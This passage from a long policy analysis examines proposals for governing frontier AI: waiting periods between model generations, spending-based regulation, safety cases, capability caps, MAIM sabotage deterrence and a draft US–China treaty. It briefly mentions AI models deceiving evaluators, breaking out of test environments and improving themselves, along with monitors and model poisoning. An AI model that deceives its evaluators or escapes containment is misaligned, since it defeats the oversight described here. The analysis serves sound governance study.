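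The amount of overlap depends on how much the new model would have helped. If research goes twice as fast with the new model as with the old one, 90 days with the old model achieve what the new one would have achieved in 45, so half the wait overlaps and the other 45 days are added to the cycle. If the new model makes research only 10 percent faster, 90 days with the old one achieve about 82 days' worth, and the wait adds only about 8 days. A waiting period therefore slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, and the overseer doesn't have to measure the speed-up. Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold does require that measurement.

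The wait would also slow a runaway process in which each model helps to build the next. Even if building a successor took only a day, the 90-day wait before each build would limit the process to eight new models in two years.

But the wait doesn't limit how much each generation improves. If each of the three generations in the last row brought twice the improvement of each of the original six, capabilities would rise as much in two years as without the rule. Critics of a loss cap have pointed out that developers can use a delay to prepare a larger jump.

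A developer that waits alone falls far behind. With half overlap, it would finish its fourth generation on day 660, while a similar rival that doesn't wait would finish on day 480. That gap is six months, and Freedom Bunker reports that, by Amodei's account, American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If both developers have to wait after each of their own models, one that was 60 days ahead stays 60 days ahead.

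Waiting may also set developers back less than the lost time suggests. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, argue that developers could move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading existing AI through the economy. A company barred from using its newest model for research during a waiting period could still earn money by selling it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

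A rule about models has to define what counts as a model, which is difficult when companies continually retrain and combine them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

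A trigger based on annual spending avoids several questions that a threshold based on training computation leaves open. Under a computation threshold, lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computation a developer uses when one model generates training data for another, and how to treat failed runs that engineers restart from a saved copy. If a developer uses a large model to find a more efficient design and then trains a small model with that design, the small model may fall below the threshold even though it is just as capable.

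A trigger based on danger also gives a company a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one could bring it under regulation. Under a spending trigger, the company has the same duties whatever it finds in testing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance, where regulators mostly supervise companies, and with medicines, where they approve each product. A drug usually doesn't become more dangerous because its manufacturer changes procedures after shipping it, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because some of the risk comes from the company. A developer could fail to stop a rival state from stealing a powerful algorithm, or it could hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, and a rule about the properties of each model wouldn't cover either.

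Company accounts determine who is covered. An overseer can check them against tax records and what the company tells investors, and false statements to tax authorities or investors can bring separate penalties. A large technology company could still dispute which of its projects count, because the sample wording covers research aimed at reasoning comparable to or better than typical human thinking. Such disputes seldom matter for a frontier developer that spends many times the threshold.

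Developers could also try to split their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that an attempt to evade them would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous AI may become cheap. If better methods cut costs by two-thirds a year, a development programme that costs $3 billion today would cost $1 billion next year and about $330 million the year after. A company could then build today's frontier models without coming near the threshold. They argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

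A spending trigger also determines only which developers have duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the duties themselves open, mentioning options from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. A careful developer with harmless models would bear the same burden as a reckless one. That is tolerable if the duty is disclosure, but inspection could be very expensive.

The spending trigger works best with duties that also don't depend on how dangerous a model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies report regularly on new capabilities and risky behaviour in any of their systems, so that nobody has to decide whether an updated model is a new one. A law could use the same trigger to impose a waiting period, requiring every company that spends over $1 billion a year to keep each new copy of a model out of AI development for 90 days. An accountant and an inspector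 with access to the computing logs could check compliance without testing the model.

Recent proposals have combined company and model triggers. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic wants the rules to eventually be based on capability instead of computation, which would bring back the measurement problem that the spending figures avoid. The FRONTIER Act also combines company and model triggers for its heaviest duties.

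### Making the developer prove its case

An overseer can also require the developer to show that a run is safe enough before it starts. The developer would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and a reviewer would accept or reject it. Compliance is easy to judge because a run without an accepted case is a violation, however dangerous the model turns out to be.

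Amodei's proposal doesn't go quite this far. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would have to assess risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. A run could therefore go ahead unless regulators blocked it, whereas reversing the burden would keep it on hold until someone approved it.

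The burden of proof matters most when experts disagree. In the earlier example, the government's experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent and the company's put it at 0.1 percent. If the government has to prove the danger, it will probably lose. If the company has to prove safety instead, it will probably have to delay, even though the burden of proof doesn't settle which estimate is right.

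Risk reports still require a threshold, because someone must decide whether they are good enough. Mowshowitz asks in thezvi who will make that decision, who will audit the reports, and who will decide what they must contain. Reports are harder to judge before training, because the model doesn't exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's capabilities are hardest to determine while it is still in training, and may be indeterminate until the end.

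A safety case for a run could instead concentrate on the conditions in which the developer will train and test the model. An outsider can check claims such as these:

- The test environment has no route to the open internet.
- No single employee can copy the model's weights.
- The monitoring system catches at least 95 of 100 violations that the reviewer plants in the records.

The first claim is directly relevant to OpenAI's July breach. The reviewer can attack the environment before the run begins and see whether anything gets out. A developer that passes all these checks may still train a dangerous model, so the parties would have to accept the list as a condition for proceeding, not as proof of safety. They would also have to agree on the figure of 95, but they can already test the monitor it describes.

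Careful work is profitable for a developer only if the reviewer can tell good cases from bad ones. Suppose a run is worth $200 million to a developer and thorough evidence costs $50 million. If a thorough case has a 90 percent chance of approval and a superficial one has 60 percent, the extra work raises the run's expected value by $60 million, which is more than it costs. If the chances are 75 and 60 percent, it adds only $30 million, and the developer does better by submitting the superficial case.

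A reversed burden can fail if a reviewer who fears blame rejects everything, as Ball expected the White House to do in June until it had a standard. It can also fail if a friendly reviewer approves everything. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic already assesses the risks before more powerful training runs, but its own Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on the assessments. That officer is hardly independent, because the company wants to start the run.

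A deadline reduces delay but creates another problem. If the law treats silence after 60 days as approval, an understaffed agency will let dangerous runs through. If it treats silence as refusal, officials can stop a company by doing nothing, without giving a reason. A careful developer would probably prefer the first rule with a well-staffed reviewer, since the developer would at least know the longest it might have to wait before starting.

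### Limits relative to the frontier

If nobody can say what level of capability is dangerous, an overseer could use today's best models as the reference point. The simplest rule would set a date and forbid training any model more capable than the best one that existed on that day. Everyone can accept this cutoff without agreeing that danger begins there.

To enforce the rule, the overseer would have to test new models and compare their scores with the old record. Close results would be hard to judge because of the same wide error ranges that made it unclear when models passed 160 on Epoch AI's index. The overseer would also need access to unreleased models, since the best model on the chosen date might not have been public. And the rule would stop a careful developer from making any further progress, even harmless progress.

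A limit's effects also depend on whether companies behind the leader may catch up. If each company has to stay at its own level, the leader keeps its advantage indefinitely. Letting the others catch up removes that advantage and gives the leader the most reason to resist.

A moving reference point would be easier for companies to accept but less effective. If no model could be more than 10 percent better than the best existing one, ten steps would raise the permitted level to about 2.6 times the original, even if every developer obeyed. The rule would need a minimum interval between steps, which would make it a kind of waiting period.

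Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) uses the speed of past progress as its reference point. It treats AI that could triple the 2020–23 pace of software progress as very dangerous, and proposes an earlier warning when the pace has doubled. A developer would reach the warning if it made three years' worth of progress at the 2020–23 pace in 18 months. For example, if the computation it needed for a given capability had been halving every year, that computation would fall to an eighth in 18 months.

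The developer would then pause at least temporarily while it investigated whether AI was the cause. This is stricter than Anthropic's later threshold for acceleration, which doesn't require a pause. Forethought also proposes that a developer commit to a maximum speed at which it can still work safely. But the developer could exceed that speed to avoid falling behind a less cautious rival, and could adopt a new policy with a higher limit. The exception has the same weakness as OpenAI's clause, because the developer would decide which rivals were less cautious.

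### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. This interval, known as breakout time, was meant to let other countries detect a violation and respond. An AI limit could work similarly. The overseer would estimate how long a skilled, well-equipped team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one, and keep that time longer than the overseer would need to find and stop the team.

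Requiring a minimum breakout time ties the limit to how quickly the overseer can act, which it knows relatively well. If it needs nine months to detect a secret project and three to shut it down, it should insist on a breakout time of at least a year. It can lengthen the breakout time by limiting the number of chips available to any one team, which it can measure. If progress were proportional to computation, halving that number would double the breakout time.

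But calculating the time is much harder for AI than for uranium, partly because a more capable AI model speeds up the work on its successor. Having some enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster, and inspectors can count the centrifuges and weigh the enriched material.

Suppose a dangerous capability is two years beyond the permitted models at the pace of progress before AI began to help much. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of about 1.3 to 3. The breakout time would then be 8 to 18 months, so an overseer that needed 12 months couldn't tell whether the limit was strict enough. The breakout time might be even shorter, because the team's models would improve as it worked.

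The two-year distance is also a guess about where danger begins, so breakout time still depends on an estimate of the danger threshold, and it adds an estimate of speed. The parties have slightly less to agree on, though, because they only need to accept that the danger is at least a certain distance away. Someone who thinks it is three years away and someone who thinks it is ten can both accept a limit that assumes two.

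If a new method shortened the breakout time, the overseer would have to lower the permitted level, and companies might have to delete or lock up models they were already using. Schelling distinguished "stop where you are" from "go back", and going back may be impossible for models that anyone can download. A careful developer would also risk losing a model that was legal when the developer paid to train it.

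Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, call pacing a vague idea. They want the government to specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, with thresholds based on rigorous analysis. They don't supply the thresholds, but they explain why rival camps might accept one. Some people oppose a limit because they doubt that AI can speed up research dramatically. If they are right, a limit that applied only after a dramatic speed-up would never take effect.

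### Who would gain from these rules

The most common complaint about Amodei's proposals is that they would protect the companies already in the lead. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that large developers can afford large legal teams and will use the rules to shut others out. Tech Trenches similarly argues that companies trying to reach the frontier would face the same overhead with far less money. If compliance costs $30 million a year, that is 3 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 0.3 percent of a $10 billion one.

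Spending triggers address part of this complaint because they exempt small companies. They don't help a challenger that has just crossed the threshold, but lawmakers could phase in the more expensive duties above it. A waiting period favours incumbents less, since it imposes a delay instead of legal fees, and the delay most sets back whichever company is improving its models fastest. Amodei has defended his proposals on similar grounds. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said that Anthropic tries very hard to design rules that slow down frontier companies, and that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content.

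Another complaint is that the numbers are arbitrary. Nobody can show that a model is dangerous on day 89 and safe on day 91, and a harmless model would have to wait just as long. But a developer can plan around a known delay, while a vague duty to act safely exposes it to a penalty it can't predict. The choice of number still matters because, with no overlap, a 60-day wait in the worked example would allow four generations in two years, compared with three for a 90-day wait. Lawmakers should therefore choose the number for a reason, such as the time an outside investigation takes, and then resist making exceptions.

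Le Pogam also calls the regulator a single point of failure, because Amodei explains how to keep AI under control but not how to control the officials who could shut it off. This objection is weaker against a fixed wait for every company above a spending threshold, because officials would have little room to favour anyone. They would have much more when deciding whether to extend a wait or accept a safety case. The law could require them to publish their reasons and let a court review each decision, but the court would have the same trouble judging the danger. Amodei's fifth principle would give officials even more discretion by letting them block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that his essay gives no values for those thresholds.

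Common Dreams reports that some safety experts make the opposite complaint, that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. They are right about the waiting period, at least. The developer in the worked example still completes three generations in two years, and any of them could be dangerous. The delay is useful only if somebody examines each model during it and has the power to act on the findings. A fixed wait could give an evaluator 90 days with a model before the developer uses it to help build another, but on day 91 someone would still have to decide whether the findings were bad enough to extend the wait.

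## Enforcement between rival states

A court may penalize a developer that ignores a stop order, but no court can force the United States or China to halt a training run. If the two countries agreed on a limit, each would have to monitor the other, decide for itself whether the other had cheated, and risk retaliation if it imposed a penalty.

A country that paused alone would achieve little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They estimate that the pause might gain a couple of years if China joined but nobody enforced it elsewhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than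 people at all cognitive tasks.

Researchers have proposed two ways to restrain both countries. Each state could threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, or both could sign a treaty with a cap so low that nobody has to work out where the danger begins.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. It would threaten to wreck the project first. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning:

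- A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even make its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless.
- Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use that power peacefully.
- The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research runs entirely without people. It could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, or end with nobody in control.
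- Frontier AI is easy to sabotage. The data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country holds back because a rival would disable its AI project before it was finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. The rival doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if the target never learns who sabotaged its project.

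Sabotage would escalate in steps. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds model poisoning, which secretly corrupts a model, and in extreme cases the destruction of chip supply chains. Starting small lets a state show that it is worried and willing to go further, much as Schelling suggested for threats too large to believe. The MAIM proposal also recommends that governments discuss what would provoke each step and avoid fortifying their data centres so heavily that they alarm rivals. It would place data centres in rural areas, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

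The main trigger for sabotage is the start of a recursion, in which AIs design the next generation by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival country were doing this. In practice, a state would act when it perceived an imminent threat, so the state imposing the penalty would also decide whether its rival deserved it.

RAND Corporation analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. A state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it has little reason to stop. Suppose superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion to a state, finishing the project would cost $500 billion, and sabotage would succeed 80 percent of the time. The remaining 20 percent chance of success is worth $2 trillion, four times the cost.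 Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 percent of the time for the project's expected value to fall below its cost.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that keeps going. Such a state has to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research. If it fortifies its projects and refuses to negotiate, it also reveals its intentions and gives others grounds for stronger action. They doubt that any state would persist against that response. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed, so a state that could afford it might improve its odds.

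### What a rival can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that neither the United States nor China can see the other's progress well enough to know when to act. Spies and satellites can track chips, data centres and computing power, but a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter just as much and leave no visible trace. In January 2025, China's DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less than American frontier models.

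Arnold saw three further difficulties. Progress may come in bursts too fast for an intelligence agency to follow. The work is spread across many companies and sites, with at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone. Finally, a spy who can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods. The rival therefore has a strong reason to keep spies out or feed them false information.

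A state could therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example of a mistaken attack, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concludes that China is racing ahead.

Mistaken attacks could easily outnumber justified ones, because recursions are rare and false alarms may be more common. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a rival has started a recursion, and that an intelligence agency would detect a real one 90 percent of the time but would also report one 10 percent of the time when there was none. In 1,000 such situations, the agency would detect 18 of the 20 real recursions and raise 98 false alarms, so only about 16 percent of its alarms would be real.

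A government that expected to lose everything by waiting might attack on those odds anyway. Its rival would know this and might strike first, which is the spiral Arnold feared. Inspections that cut false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 65 percent, so better information would help a great deal. Arnold thought MAIM could be improved with more indicators and clear thresholds for action.

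Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on and sabotage each other's projects anyway, and that agreed steps and inspections would make this less chaotic. The argument is reasonable if governments adopt the inspections, but adopting only the threats would make sabotage more acceptable without reducing false alarms.

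The balance could also deteriorate over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to block cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

Other RAND papers propose ways to reduce the temptation to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the US AI sector more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Greater resilience is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable.

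### The dispute over red lines

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concluded that MAIM, in its current form, did not meet the conditions that scholars consider necessary for deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MIRI's David Abecassis objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so a rival that waited for one to begin would have no time to respond. They answer that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if this one proves too late.

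Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce vague words such as "reasonable". If talks fail to make a limit clear, Hendrycks and Khoja think a state can use an early, mild act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

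MAIM needs more vagueness than these examples support. A power grid failure is obvious, so the two sides can disagree only about who caused it and how much damage is too much. A recursion is harder to notice because it takes place inside a company, and the difference between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them is a matter of degree. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, was unsure whether the company's progress had doubled, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge from much less information. Courts can also settle what "reasonable" means in a particular case, but rival governments have no comparable authority to settle their disagreements.

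Sabotage is also an unreliable way to communicate a limit. It can stop a project without anyone knowing who was responsible, but the victim has to realise that it was sabotage and understand what provoked it. An engineer whose training run fails for no obvious reason may just restart it.

Hendrycks and Khoja report that two other critics, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubted in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that either country could gain a decisive lead, because the countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming advantage. Neither side can prove its case before a recursion happens, and a government that agrees with Wildeford and Delaney has little reason to risk a war over one.

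### A treaty with a deliberately low cap

Scher and colleagues propose a numerical limit well below the point where they expect danger. They drafted a full treaty, led by the United States and China, to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
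| Training with more than 10^22 FLOP but below those limits | Allowed with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored site |

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they based their cap on existing models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and models trained at around that scale did not seem dangerous with the methods of 2025. They set the cap slightly lower, at 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better methods.

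To accept this cap, governments need to agree only that runs below it are safe enough. A government that thinks danger begins at 10^25 FLOP and one that thinks it begins at 10^28 can both sign. The cap also avoids the problem in the climate experiments, where cooperation collapsed because players did not know how much restraint would be enough.

The treaty also removes the need to prove that a particular run is dangerous, because it defines any unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An inspector would have to show only how much computation the developer used, not an "imminent catastrophic risk" as under the American bills.

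The treaty would forbid many harmless models. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and California's threshold is a hundred times higher. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But a government that thinks the danger is remote would still have to give up most future progress in general-purpose AI.

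### Tracking the chips and punishing violators

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them to declared sites and register them. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The cap of sixteen H100s would affect few private individuals, because that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A site could exceed the cap and still be too small to find by its cooling equipment, so the treaty relies heavily on these records.

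Inspectors at each site would check what the chips were doing. They could require slow network connections between chips, which allow an existing model to answer questions but make it hard to train a new one. If they could not tell whether a site was complying, it would have to switch off its chips.

Under the draft treaty, a country could ask for an inspection of a suspected secret site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council approved the inspection unanimously. The Council's original members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep using their own intelligence services, and by protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum.

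Penalties would begin with a demand for an explanation within five days. The council could then order closer monitoring, make the violator hand over chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

The treaty thus ends with the same threat as MAIM, but with a clearer assurance. The attacker would have to state publicly which activities it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed would be unlikely to honour that promise. The council is supposed to review whether each attack was justified,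 but an attacker on the council could veto a finding against itself.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, which would loosen both a fixed cap and the limit on unmonitored clusters. They calculate that 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, or roughly 5 × 10^23 in a year. The table converts both into the computation that the same capability would have needed when the treaty began.

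| Years after the treaty begins | Largest run under the cap | One year on 16 unmonitored H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 8 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. After two years, someone with $500,000 worth of unmonitored chips could illegally train its equivalent in a year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

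The technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The treaty would also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on faster chips and on ways to spread training over many small sites. If the ban slowed progress so that the computation needed for a given capability fell by about a quarter each year instead of two-thirds, a hundredfold reduction would take about 16 years instead of about four.

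To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers, with perhaps a few hundred of them critical. They concede that a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary hardware would be harder to catch.

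The research ban requires the kind of judgement that the cap was meant to avoid. An inspector can check the cap by counting operations, but under the ban somebody has to decide whether a paper on more efficient medical models "materially" advances superintelligence. A committee that could not agree on where danger begins might not agree on that either.

Events have also weakened one of the treaty's assumptions. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up superintelligence development much just by running. They acknowledged that if models could substantially automate AI research, controls would have to cover the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. A treaty signed now would have to stop such models from doing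 forbidden research on legal chips, and inspectors would find that research much harder to detect than a training run.

### What the nuclear treaties could count

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals without an authority above them. Under the START I treaty of 1991, each agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads on a total of 1,600 missiles and bombers. They exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons, shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and allowed hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

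The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a limit of 6,000 warheads, though nobody believed that one more would make the difference between safety and danger. They could agree because both could count missiles and each gained from the other's reductions. This is good evidence for the approach of Scher and colleagues, who also chose to limit something countable. MAIM has no numerical limit, although Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections will eventually make its limits more precise.

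AI differs from missiles in ways that weaken the comparison. START's limits kept their meaning because published research didn't triple the power of existing missiles every year, as it can triple what the same AI chips can do. Missiles also have few civilian uses, whereas the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a hospital's software. Analysts at the National Institute for Public Policy say that applying the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI is a category error, because they regard AI as a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons.

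The main difference from nuclear arms control is how much a cheat could gain. If one side had hidden 16 extra missiles, it would have exceeded the limit by 1 percent, and the other would still have had thousands of warheads to retaliate with. Cheating brought little advantage, so even imperfect inspections could deter it. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, argues that one hidden AI project could be decisive, as do Scher and colleagues. If they are right, AI inspections have to be far more reliable than the missile inspections of the 1990s.

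Withdrawal is also a weaker penalty for violating an AI agreement than for violating START. If one country caught the other cheating on START, it could leave the treaty and rebuild its forces. A country that discovered a secret AI project could resume its own training, but it might already be too far behind for that to help.

### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a slowdown. When Amodei called for one in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives" and provoking confrontation. Trump rejected the idea the same day, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian-language account of a Washington Post report.

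House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would lose America its lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable but also thought it important to stay ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who saw both the call for a slowdown and the resistance to it as attempts to contain China. The National Institute for Public Policy suspects the opposite, that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tried to catch up. Because each side expects a limit to favour the other, it would be hard to get them to agree even to a clear and verifiable one.

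The two governments recognise some of the same dangers. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists the risks that models will improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Under the framework, developers should check safety during training, but this is only guidance. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, although regulators can inspect how those companies trained their models.

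Fear of a catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in late September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on "super intelligence", their name for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, but neither measure limits training. The next exchange is due no later than November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

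Even the incident channel needs a threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to report to each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. This is easier to agree on than a threshold for dangerous training, because the break-in has already happened and the victim can often confirm it. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, so the channel could be a first step. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

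At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this.

### Chips as leverage

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. In principle, it could withhold chips until China accepted a limit on training and then resume sales, as Truman did with supplies to the French army.

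So far the US government has used its export controls mainly to stay ahead of China. China's minister of state security complained in September that some countries restrict access to technology under the pretext of national security. If the US would keep the controls whatever China did about safety, they give China no reason to accept a limit. To use them as leverage, the US would have to specify which limit China must accept for the controls to end, and China would have to believe that the US would end them.

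Chip controls also work slowly. Truman could cut off an army that had no other source of supplies, but China already has chips and is developing its own. If AI chips last four years and a country has bought them steadily, it will still have about three-quarters of its stock a year after the last delivery. As the controls continue, China has more reason to replace American chips and would concede less to get them back.

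The draft treaty rewards countries for joining by letting them buy chips and use them under inspection. Non-members could buy neither the chips nor the machines that make them. The United States could try something similar on a small scale by licensing H200 exports to China only for data centres that admit inspectors. It could check compliance chip by chip and stop the next shipment if China expelled the inspectors, and neither government would have to decide how dangerous any model was. But inspectors would see only the sites with American chips, and China could train its most advanced models elsewhere.
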